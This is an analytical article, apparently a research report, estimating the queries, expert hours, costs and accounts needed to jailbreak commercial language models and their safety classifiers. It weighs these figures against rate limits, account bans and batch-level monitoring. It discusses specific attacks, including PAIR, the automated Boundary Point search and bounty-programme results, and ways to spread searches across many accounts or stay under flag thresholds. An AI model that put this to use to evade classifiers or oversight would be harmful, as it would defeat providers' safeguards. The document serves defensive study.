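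Kaneko and Baldwin did not test the signals providers send when they block a request. By their reasoning, a notice that names the policy area, as Anthropic's usually does, should save the attacker some queries compared with OpenAI's vaguer delays, but nobody has measured how many. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, suggests that a provider could treat disclosure and rate limits as one budget. If each reply reveals $I$ bits and the provider allows $N$ queries an hour, the attacker learns at most $N \cdot I$ bits an hour, so a provider that wants to show developers more could allow fewer queries. According to the article, the estimates of $I$ are approximate, and real services also leak information in other ways, such as through response times.

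### Judges, accounts and old models

Nearly all of these counts use one model to judge whether another has misbehaved, and the judge's errors matter more when an attack gets many tries. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless answers is 63%. The attack would stop at the first one and appear to have worked quickly.

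Chao and colleagues compared six judges with three human experts on 100 examples. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often but counted 16% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, the judge they chose, did so for only 7%, but it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, which would make an attack seem to need more queries than it did. Its false positives can't have been spread evenly over all answers, because it found no jailbreaks in about 9,000 answers from Claude 2, to which PAIR sent up to 90 queries for each of 100 requests. It evidently doesn't mistake plain refusals for jailbreaks, so its false positives are probably vague or partial answers. Kaneko and Baldwin used a looser test, counting an answer as a jailbreak whenever OpenAI's moderation tool flagged it as harmful, whether or not it would have helped anyone.

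Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reading every flagged answer themselves. Their standard was still lenient, because they counted an incomplete answer as a success if it contained relevant information.

He and colleagues randomly resampled the requests 2,000 times to test how much their results depended on which requests they used. The curves kept their general shape, but the ranges for some attacks overlapped, so a gap of a few points between two methods means little. The resampling did not account for disagreements between judges or variation between repeated runs of the attacks.

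A larger difference between these experiments and a real attack is that the researchers kept their accounts. The procedure of He and colleagues does not simulate account closures after suspicious queries. In some of their runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the service they used to reach the model explicitly marked 40% of the queries as blocked by a content filter. At 14 to 16 queries per request, that is about six blocked queries per request, and the attack continued anyway. Query counts from such a study show how many queries an attacker would need if the provider never acted against the account.

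The test sets also poorly represent the worst cases. They cover a broad range of harmful requests, while companies concentrate their defences on a few subjects. An average across all the requests would hide a gap like the one Davies reported between biological misuse and other subjects.

Tests on older or open-weight models are also a weak basis for judging what an attacker faces on a leading company's service today. Four of the five models in the main *Fair ASR* comparison have public weights, and the fifth, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) still compares eight attacks on three small open models, two of them from 2023, using 50 requests and without claiming that the differences are statistically significant. Researchers have good reasons to choose such models, which are cheap and don't change during an experiment.

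### Counts on newer models

In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 requests, with up to 20 target queries for each request. The older attacks did much worse. Random variation succeeded on 7% of requests to GPT-5, 2% to Gemini and 12% to Claude. The rewriting method, which had almost never failed on the older models, fell to 31% on GPT-5, 54% on Gemini and 21% on Claude. This experiment used a stricter judge, which probably explains some of the fall. But on the larger gpt-oss model, which was tested in both experiments, the rewriting method fell only from 100% to 83%, so most of the difference on GPT-5 seems to come from the model itself.

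A new attack closed much of the gap. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 queries, with an average of 7.19. Tan and colleagues also tested smaller commercial models, with ten queries per request. The first three rows below give the results of the new attack by He and colleagues, and the last three those of the attack by Tan and colleagues:

| Model | Queries allowed | Success | Queries per success |
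|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 | 85% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 80% | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 46% | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 78% | 13 at most |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10 | 66% | 15 at most |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 19% | 53 at most |

Tan and colleagues don't report average queries for these models, so the last three figures assume that every request used all ten queries. In both studies, the researchers designed the best-performing attack themselves, so they had good reason to tune it well. Iterative refinement, the method behind the original claim of twenty queries, succeeded on 2% of requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 within ten queries.

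*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested more capable Claude models and gives the share of attempts that at least four of five judges ruled harmful. On the two families of attack that all three models faced, the share was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1, so the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 was lost in the next release. These rates mean one success in about 17, 37 and 12 attempts, but an attempt may involve more than one query, so the number of queries could be higher. Fixed disguises that ignore the model's answers did far worse. In roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. An attacker who relied on them would need hundreds of attempts for each answer from Opus 4.8 and thousands for each from Fable 5, and bans ought to catch that kind of traffic.

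*ADVERSA* (2026) shows that jailbreaks can succeed very quickly on three recent models, but it ran too few conversations to show how often. Its attacker held five conversations with each model and succeeded in two with Claude Opus 4.6, one with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one with GPT-5.2, always in the first or second round. With one success in five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The helper model also refused to write three of the attacks on Gemini.

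The larger studies also leave out conversations. He and colleagues sent every attempt as a fresh request, with no memory of the previous one. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) write in *TRACE* that better training and filters have greatly weakened jailbreaks that fit into a single message, and that attackers now spread a request over several innocent-looking ones. Each message is a query to the target model, so one such attempt takes several. Miah and colleagues trained a small Llama model to assess the whole conversation before each reply, which cut the average success rate of seven such attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. If failed conversations are at least as long as successful ones, the number of queries per success rose at least fivefold.

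These query counts can replace one of the guesses in Greenblatt's calculation. At 8.5 queries per success, someone who wants a single answer from GPT-5 would face a 35% chance of detection by a monitor that flags 5% of queries, so about two times out of three they would get the answer before being banned. A project that needs 100 different answers, with a new search for each, would take about 850 queries on GPT-5 and 3,100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even a monitor that flagged 1% of them would almost certainly catch the attacker, as long as its detections were independent. A universal jailbreak would let the attacker avoid a new search for each answer. Companies have built separate classifiers largely to prevent universal jailbreaks, and most of the attacks counted here never had to get past such a classifier.

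## Queries and expert hours needed to get past separate classifiers

Separate classifiers make jailbreaks harder to find partly because a block reveals little about why an attempt failed. When a model writes its own refusal, the wording can show which part of the request caused it, and a helper model can use that to write a better attempt. A classifier only blocks an attempt or lets it through. It blocks nearly all early attempts, so the attacker can't tell which ones came close and are worth improving. Even a notice that names the policy area doesn't help much, because it names the same area every time.

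The measure of information that Kaneko and Baldwin used can show how large this effect is. If the classifier lets through a share $p$ of attempts, then one yes-or-no reply carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. When one attempt in 100 gets through, that is about 0.08 bits per reply. When one in 1,000 gets through, it is about 0.011 bits. Under their rule that the number of queries rises as the information per reply falls, the second search would take about seven times as many queries as the first.

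The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that random search, which ignores the replies, failed entirely even against basic classifiers. Sending random variations succeeded on most requests within 100 queries when an attacker faced only a model's own refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared refusal training and separate classifiers on the same random sample of attempts that human testers had sent to a guarded Claude model. With refusal training alone, the model gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding a classifier on the inputs cut this to 2%, and adding a second one on the outputs cut it to 0.5%. The refusal training seems to have contributed little, since a version of the model without it gave harmful answers to only 16%. The team thinks the 16% figure was so low because testers, trying to avoid the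 classifiers, had often changed the question so much that the answer was no longer harmful.

### Anthropic's tests with human attackers

The classifiers in that study are named after a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. Anthropic had a model generate training examples from the list, so it could cover a new danger by changing the list and retraining the classifiers.

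Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The strongest participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all of their reports combined. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which was too much for a commercial product.

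Anthropic then developed a more usable version of the classifiers, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and held a public test on chemical weapons from February 3 to 10, 2025. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and considered another borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and rework the jailbreak for some other questions.

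The total of 300,000 queries includes those from everyone who failed, so it is not the number needed to find a universal jailbreak. The average participant had about 885 interactions over 11 hours, and Anthropic did not publish the winner's count. One success is too few to estimate a rate. If each interaction had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, the result would be consistent with any chance between about one in 54,000 and one in 12 million.

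Participants also faced easier conditions than a real attacker would. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone planning an attack would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week. It says that on a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update them if it found a weakness.

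### Four generations of classifiers

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four designs that testers had attacked under similar rules, for rewards of up to $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it answered at least six of eight weapons questions with half the detail of an unguarded model or more:

| Design | Test queries | Serious jailbreaks | Queries per serious jailbreak | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
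|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Two stages, simple formula first | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

Getting past separate classifiers takes far more queries than getting past a model's own refusals. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the best attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed about 31 queries for each harmful answer. Against the newest classifiers, testers sent 198,000 queries for a jailbreak that answered at least six questions, or at most 33,000 queries per question. That is up to about a thousand times as many, though the testers' weapons questions were probably harder to begin with.

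The improvement from one design to the next is less certain than it appears in the table. If the newest design were no better than the oldest, testers would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading criteria, and paid more for jailbreaks that answered everything. Those changes should have helped the testers, so the newer designs may be stronger than their counts suggest.

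Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found some universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The zeros in the last column therefore do not mean that universal jailbreaks were impossible.

A bug in the software around a classifier can also make these counts irrelevant. In the first reward programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. They left it out of their results because the classifier had worked, but the answers would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

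There is less public evidence on Anthropic's later Fable 5. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* reports that an outside reward programme of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak. Even so, the true rate could be as high as about one every 330 hours. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have got past the model's safeguards shortly after its release and published screenshots. Anthropic denied that the screenshots showed a jailbreak of its safety measures. Neither report gives a query count.

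### An automated attack for a few hundred dollars

In February 2026, the Institute announced that its own program had found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that, to its knowledge, no earlier fully automated black-box attack had succeeded against its classifiers, and that this one would have met the standard for its reward programme.

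The program sent about 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system at a cost of about $330, and about 800,000 to OpenAI's at a cost of about $210. The prices per query are

$$\frac{\$330}{660{,}000} = \$0.0005 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\$210}{800{,}000} \approx \$0.00026,$$

or roughly 20 queries for a cent at Anthropic and 38 at OpenAI. Even at a cent per query, twenty times what the Institute paid, the search against Anthropic would have cost $6,600. The novice with $30,000 whom Clymer and colleagues describe could afford that, so the price of queries is hardly an obstacle.

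The two totals don't show which company has the better defence. The OpenAI figure covers only the input classifier, whereas Anthropic's system also checks the answers. The jailbreaks also differed in quality. The Institute tried them on biological misuse questions that the program had not used in its search, and scored each answer by how many specific technical details it contained:

| Target | Average score | Best score in 50 tries per question |
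|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, with extra prompting | 68% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI's input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% |

To reach the scores in the last column, an attacker would have to recognise the best of 50 answers, which the Institute did with a scoring guide. For a novice without one, the average score is a better estimate.

Unlike an ordinary customer's accounts, the Institute's were exempt from bans. The Institute says the repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned, so the $330 leaves out the cost of the accounts that a search like this would use up. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the research paper on the attack, also notes that the search triggers a relatively large number of flags, and recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

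It also leaves out most of the labour. The attack took months of research and development. When a researcher at a leading AI company tried to reproduce it, the work took several weeks even with the Institute's help. The program also dealt only with the classifier, so the Institute added a basic jailbreak that a person had found to get past the model's own refusals. The Institute describes this jailbreak as much easier to develop.

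Anthropic and OpenAI saw the results before publication and have since added defences against this attack. The figures of 660,000 and 800,000 describe the two systems before those changes, and the Institute has not published how many queries the attack would need now.

### Expert hours as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute often measures a model's defences by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies reported that this took ten minutes for one model and seven hours for another released six months later. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same figures and puts the increase at about 40-fold. Both figures are for biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily.

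The comparison is a little uneven because the experts used an already public weakness against the first model, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding it. For the second model, they had to invent a new attack. The 40-fold rise therefore reflects the difference between using a known jailbreak and finding a new one. The defender still gains, because the experts needed the seven hours only once the public attacks had stopped working.

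Progress has also been uneven. Jailbreaking one model took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harms. Davies says the time also differs between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes and others five hours. The Institute's report adds that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Cybersecurity safeguards still seem easier to get past than biology safeguards. The Decoder reported that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify the final version.

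According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the Institute also found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for the next model in every round of testing, often within hours. They did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received, but the Institute expects more testing to turn up similar ones. One reason may be that OpenAI's monitoring system catches less in cybersecurity than in biology. On a set of deliberately difficult test cases, it caught 80.6% of those in cybersecurity and 94.8% of those in biology.

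An outsider would need more hours than that. OpenAI let the Institute read its policy wording and its monitoring model's reasoning, and showed it the classifiers' verdicts in real time, so the testers learned much more from each query than whether it was blocked. Four private testing firms had similar access for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all of their findings before release.

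OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of multi-step cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, and after further fixes it completed none. People with inside information apparently did better in a few hours than this search, which suggests that knowing how the defence works helps an attacker more than computing power does.

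### When hours matter more than queries

When people search by hand, more queries take more hours. Participants in Anthropic's public test averaged about 80 interactions an hour, and the testers of its newest classifiers averaged about 114 attempts. At 114 an hour, the Institute's 660,000 queries would have taken one person about 5,800 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, but the program could send them unattended.

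Hours are the better measure of what such an attack demands. Suppose developing the program had taken one researcher three months at $10,000 a month. The labour would have cost $30,000, which is about 90 times the price of the queries and equal to the whole budget of the novice that Clymer and colleagues consider. Money might not be enough, since few people could do the work. The Institute notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may have less time and fewer queries and may struggle to reproduce the method.

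The number of queries is a better measure of what the provider can see than the number of expert hours. The provider's logs would show 660,000 requests, but not three months of planning on the attacker's own computer. An attack that takes an expert seven hours and 50 queries would be much harder to notice than one that takes an hour and 50,000 queries, though it would cost the attacker more.

Hours are harder to count. Sharma and colleagues estimated them by dividing the usage logs into short periods, counting each period in which a participant was active, and adjusting the total to match what participants reported. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that relying on self-reports may make this too high. But the logs don't record time an attacker spends thinking about the problem away from the service, which could make it too low.

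The estimate also depends on whose hours are counted. The person who found the only serious jailbreak in Anthropic's newest design reported 30 hours of work, but all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736. In the dispute over Karnofsky's post, one commenter argued that a ten-hour jailbreak would be trivial next to a 2,000-hour weapons project. Thirty hours would add 1.5% to such a project, while 1,736 would add 87%. The smaller figure applies to an attacker who already knows they are as good as the successful tester. Someone who picked a tester at random to find a jailbreak should expect to need closer to 1,736 hours, and might never succeed.

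Expert times can't easily be converted into novice times. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its own seven hours but has not measured how much longer, even though these defences are mainly meant to stop novices.

### Spreading the search over many answers

The search for a universal jailbreak is expensive, but the attacker pays for it once. If a search takes $S$ queries and the attacker then collects $m$ answers with $u$ use queries each, the total per answer is

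$$\frac{S}{m}+u.$$

With $S = 660{,}000$, the search adds the following to each answer:

| Answers collected | Search queries per answer | Search cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66,000 | $33 |
| 100 | 6,600 | $3.30 |
| 1,000 | 660 | $0.33 |
| 10,000 | 66 | $0.03 |

Even spread over 1,000 answers, the search takes far more queries than asking the questions. It takes 660 queries per answer, and trying each question 50 times to get a better answer would raise the total only to 710. The attacker would need about 21,000 answers to bring the search down to 31 queries per answer, the number needed to get a harmful answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the experiment by He and colleagues. An attacker with 100 questions would fall far short of that, so the classifier still enormously increases the number of queries needed for a project of that size.

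An attacker who planned on 1,000 answers but got only 100 before the provider fixed the jailbreak would have used 6,600 search queries per answer. This gives attackers a reason to collect their answers quickly, and providers a reason to watch for sudden bursts of use. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks allows a higher rating when no quick fix is available.

A fix makes the attacker search again, but it doesn't take away the tools. If the provider's fixes force the attacker to run $r$ searches in all, the total becomes

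$$\frac{rS}{m}+u.$$

With ten searches and 1,000 answers, the attacker makes 6,600 search queries per answer and pays $3,300 in total. The attacker doesn't have to repeat the months of development, because the same program can search for a new jailbreak. The Institute makes this point about its own attack, which it describes as a general method that better classifiers alone may not stop. If a developer retrained its classifier every day, as the hypothetical developer of Clymer and colleagues does, an attacker with such a program would therefore need little extra labour but many more queries. On ordinary accounts, each new search would also set off its own flags.

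Attackers can also share a jailbreak. If one person runs the search and 1,000 others use the result once each, the average is again 660 search queries per answer, but the 1,000 users send almost none of them. For this reason the Institute withheld its code, its jailbreaks and some details of the method.

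## How far rate limits slow an attack

At the rate limits that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish, one account could finish a search of 660,000 queries in a few hours.

### What the limits are

How high a provider sets its caps on requests, tokens and monthly spending depends on the customer's tier, which usually rises as the customer uses the service and pays for it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI listed these limits for two of their leading models:

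| Model and tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, lowest | 4,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out | $500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, middle | 10,000 | 5 million in, 1 million out | $1,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, top | 13,000 | 10 million in, 2 million out | $200,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, lowest | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| GPT-6 Astra, middle | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 |
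| GPT-6 Astra, top | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |

Anthropic doesn't publish the limits of its "Evaluation" tier, where new customers may start. It says the tier's lower limits are part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

OpenAI automatically moves customers to higher rate-limit tiers as they buy credit. The lowest paid tier requires $5 in total purchases, the middle one $100 and the top one $500. In September, the top tier still required $1,000. Anthropic doesn't let customers buy their way up. It assigns tiers itself, and a customer can ask for higher limits after using at least half of the current ones, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* Google's second paid tier requires $100 in payments and three days since the first payment, and its third requires $1,000 and 30 days. Google shows each customer's request limits only to that customer, but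 it publishes a spending cap of $10 in any ten minutes on the first paid tier and $200 on the other two.

Anthropic applies these limits to the whole organisation, OpenAI to the organisation and each project within it, and Google to the project. None applies them to individual users or keys (the secret codes programs use to identify their accounts), so extra keys don't give an attacker a larger allowance. An attacker who reaches the model through another company's product shares that company's allowance with all its other users. OpenAI advises but does not require such companies to cap what each user can send in a day, week or month, and to consider reviewing anyone who exceeds the cap.

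### The delay for three sizes of attack

If an attack needs $N$ queries and each of $k$ accounts may send $R$ requests per minute, the limit forces it to take at least

$$T = \frac{N}{kR}$$

minutes. For a single account, $k = 1$, the published request limits give these delays:

| Requests per minute | 20 queries | 10,000 queries | 660,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (Opus 5.5, lowest tier) | 0.3 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 2.75 hours |
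| 5,000 (Astra, lowest) | 0.24 seconds | 2 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10,000 (both, middle) | 0.12 seconds | 1 minute | 66 minutes |
| 13,000 (Opus 5.5, top) | 0.09 seconds | 46 seconds | 51 minutes |
| 15,000 (Astra, top) | 0.08 seconds | 40 seconds | 44 minutes |

PAIR is known for the figure of 20 queries. Hughes and colleagues allowed their random variation attack up to 10,000, and *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* used 660,000 in its automated search against Anthropic's classifiers.

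The rate limit makes no practical difference to a 20-query attack at any tier. PAIR has to wait for each reply, so at ten seconds a reply, 20 queries take more than three minutes even without a limit. People who search by hand are slower. Those who tested Anthropic's classifiers made roughly 80 to 114 attempts an hour, or fewer than two a minute.

In October 2025, Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest tier only 50 requests per minute. At that rate, 20 queries take 24 seconds, 10,000 take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and 660,000 take 9.2 days. The lowest tier for Opus 5.5 now allows 80 times as many, the same as the top tier allowed then. If the Evaluation tier has a limit similar to the old lowest tier's, a new customer could still need days to send 660,000 queries, at least until Anthropic raised the limit.

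### Token limits and spending caps

The request limit is often not the one an attacker reaches first. Suppose each query contains 1,000 tokens and gets an answer of 500. On the lowest tier for Opus 5.5, the output limit of 400,000 tokens then allows only 800 queries per minute. OpenAI counts whichever is larger, the estimated length of the request or the longest answer the customer has allowed, so its lowest tier would permit 1,000. The search of 660,000 queries would take:

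| Tier | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 13.75 hours | 11 hours |
| Middle | 5.5 hours | 2.75 hours |
| Top | 2.75 hours | 44 minutes |

On the lowest tier, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has the same request limit as Opus 5.5 but only a quarter of the token allowance, so the search would take 55 hours on Fable 5.2. These times are overestimates if a classifier blocks most attempts before the model answers. Anthropic counts only the output tokens that the model produces, so the input limit would then matter more, and the search on Opus 5.5 would take about 5.5 hours on the lowest tier.

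OpenAI also restricts how quickly traffic can grow. As a rule of thumb, it tells customers who reach a million input tokens per minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. An attacker on the top tier who started at that level and followed the rule would need about two hours for the search, compared with 44 minutes at full speed.

Spending caps can cause much longer delays, depending on what a query costs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A query of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, and an answer of 500 tokens adds 2.5 cents. At 3.5 cents each, 660,000 queries would cost $23,100. The input alone would cost $6,600, and an account capped at $500 a month would need 14 months to send it all.

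An attacker on OpenAI's service could soon raise that cap to $200,000, because buying $500 of credit is enough to reach the top tier. Anthropic's cap is harder to raise by paying more, but the whole search against its classifiers cost about $330, so a search at that price would fit within a single month on the lowest tier. Google's first paid tier has a total billing cap of $250 in addition to its ten-minute limit. At a cent per query, an attacker would reach the billing cap after 25,000 queries, which would take about four hours under the ten-minute limit.

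### More accounts, less delay

An attacker with ten accounts, each limited to 4,000 requests per minute, could finish the 660,000 queries in 16.5 minutes. How much a rate limit slows an attack therefore depends on how well the provider restricts the number of accounts one person can open.

That control has failed on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which would take about ten seconds at a limit of 4,000 requests per minute and less than 15 minutes at a limit of 50. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, according to Anthropic, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The 660,000 queries would come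 to 33 per account if divided among 20,000 accounts.

These developers were copying Claude's abilities, which is easier to divide among accounts than a search for a jailbreak. An attacker who bases each attempt on earlier replies has to combine results from all the accounts and wait for some of them before continuing, so ten times as many accounts would probably make the search less than ten times as fast.

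The more accounts an attacker has, the stricter the limit would also need to be. To make the search last 30 days, a provider would have to limit an attacker with one account to about 15 requests per minute. If the attacker had 20,000 accounts, the limit would have to be about one request per day for each account, and no ordinary customer would pay for such a service.

### The cost to everyone else

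Even 15 requests per minute would be too few for many businesses. If a company's assistant has 1,000 users who each send a message every ten minutes, the company needs 100 requests per minute, so 85 of every 100 messages would fail. Because the limit covers the whole organisation, one heavy user who used up the allowance would also cut off everyone else.

Providers set limits mainly to share computing capacity and control bills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all mention abuse among their reasons, but OpenAI's example is a malicious user overloading the service with requests. OpenAI also cites fair access and managing the load on its machines. Anthropic adds that its limits reduce unintentional overspending, and Google says its spending limits protect customers from unexpected charges. A jailbreak search that stays within the limits doesn't interfere with any of these aims.

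Rate limits closely follow computing capacity, as Anthropic's changes in May 2026 show. Anthropic had arranged to use all the computing power at one of SpaceX's data centres, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and said that this and other recent deals had allowed it to raise its limits. It doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for most paying subscribers, and raised the limits for programs that call its Opus models "considerably". Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) noted that customers had recently complained about usage limits. A provider that kept limits low to slow down jailbreaks would therefore be turning away business it had the capacity to serve, and could lose customers to a competitor.

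### Slowing only the accounts that raise suspicion

A provider could avoid most of that problem by leaving ordinary limits high and slowing only accounts with many flags. If it cut those accounts to one request per minute, the 660,000-query search, which triggers many flags, would take about 458 days on one account or 46 days on ten. With 20,000 accounts it would still take only 33 minutes, so the effectiveness of this measure also depends on how many accounts the attacker can get.

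A rule that slows accounts for flagged requests would work better if its threshold were a share of each account's requests rather than a daily count. Anthropic measured one flag per 2,000 exchanges on real traffic. At that rate, a company that sends 100,000 harmless requests a day would collect about 50 flags, and a rule that slowed accounts after ten flags in a day would slow it within five hours. If the provider instead slowed accounts only when more than 5% of their requests were flagged, the company would be at a hundredth of the threshold, while an attacker whose early attempts the classifier nearly always blocks would be far above it.

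Short attacks could avoid triggering either rule. In the runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6 described earlier, the service blocked about six queries per harmful request, which is below a threshold of ten. A percentage rule could miss short attacks too, because a provider can't tell much from the share of an account's first few requests that were flagged.

OpenAI can hold back answers for extra checks when a user may be breaking its rules. *Safety checks* calls this an "initial, lower-consequence intervention". The delay doesn't necessarily limit how many requests a user can have in progress at once, so it would slow an attacker who waits for every reply more than one who sends thousands of variations in parallel. OpenAI doesn't publish how long the delays last. It expects its cybersecurity safeguards, which include temporary suspensions, to affect only a small portion of traffic, but warns that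 they may occasionally flag legitimate security work. An innocent researcher would lose less from a slower account than from a suspended one, so a provider can justify slowing accounts on weaker evidence.

### Deterrence and time to react

The published limits alone would deter few attackers. They would most clearly deter someone who plans a search of hundreds of thousands of queries at around a cent each, has only one or two accounts, and can't move up from a low tier. The spending cap would stretch that search over many months, and the jailbreak might stop working before the attacker could use it. Rate limits do almost nothing against a 20-query attack or a patient expert working by hand, and they delay a 10,000-query attack by only a few minutes.

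For a large search by someone with a higher tier or more accounts, the limit mainly gives the provider time to react. On one account at 4,000 requests per minute, a provider that reacted within an hour would stop the search after 240,000 queries, a little over a third of the way through. If the provider took a day, the search would have finished long before. At 50 requests per minute, reacting after a day would stop the search at 72,000 queries, or 11% of the total. If the provider retrained its classifiers daily, as Clymer and colleagues imagine, it would interrupt the slower search nine times and the faster one probably not at all.

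Some current enforcement procedures allow far more time than a large search needs. In its guidance for GPT-5, OpenAI says it returns an error and emails a warning when an organisation repeatedly reaches a high level of risk, and withdraws access if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. It may block an individual user sooner in a clear case. At 1,000 queries per minute, an attacker could send about ten million queries in seven days, enough for 15 searches of 660,000 queries each, unless the errors or an earlier block interfered with them.

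## How providers notice an attack spread over many requests

Suppose a classifier blocks 659,999 of an attacker's 660,000 attempts. It has made only one mistake, but the attacker now has a jailbreak. A system that evaluates each request separately can't detect the pattern in the blocked attempts that would have revealed the search.

A provider that logs requests can look for near-copies of the same request, an unusual number of flags, or more traffic than that kind of customer normally sends. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls close similarity among refused requests a strong indicator that someone is working towards a jailbreak. It also suggests watching for sudden changes in what a user asks for, such as a move from general questions to requests for sensitive data.

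Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. A company that sorts 50,000 customer reviews sends the same instructions 50,000 times and changes only the review. When the classifier blocks a chemist's question, the chemist will often rephrase it and try again. Thousands of near-copies of a request that the classifier keeps blocking are much harder to explain innocently.

Batch-level monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute argues for it based on how its own automated search works. The search finds the boundary between what a classifier blocks and what it lets through, and even a better classifier has such a boundary.

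Better classifiers seem to make the search longer, which gives the monitoring more to find. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the same method needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries against a simple classifier made by prompting a small OpenAI model, and more than 20 times as many against Anthropic's classifiers. The paper advises providers to copy ordinary cybersecurity practice, in which some checks run immediately, others run later on the logs, and designers assume that any single check will sometimes fail. It says only that batch-level systems "may be able to detect" the search.

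### Detectors that remember earlier queries

Researchers first developed this kind of monitoring for image classifiers. An attacker can fool such a classifier by changing a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Without the weights, finding the right change can take thousands of queries, each a slight variation on the last. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that remembers what each account has sent:

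1. It converts every picture into a short list of numbers, chosen so that similar-looking pictures get similar numbers.
2. It finds the 50 earlier pictures from the same account that are closest to the new one, and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, it reports an attack, and the provider can close the account.

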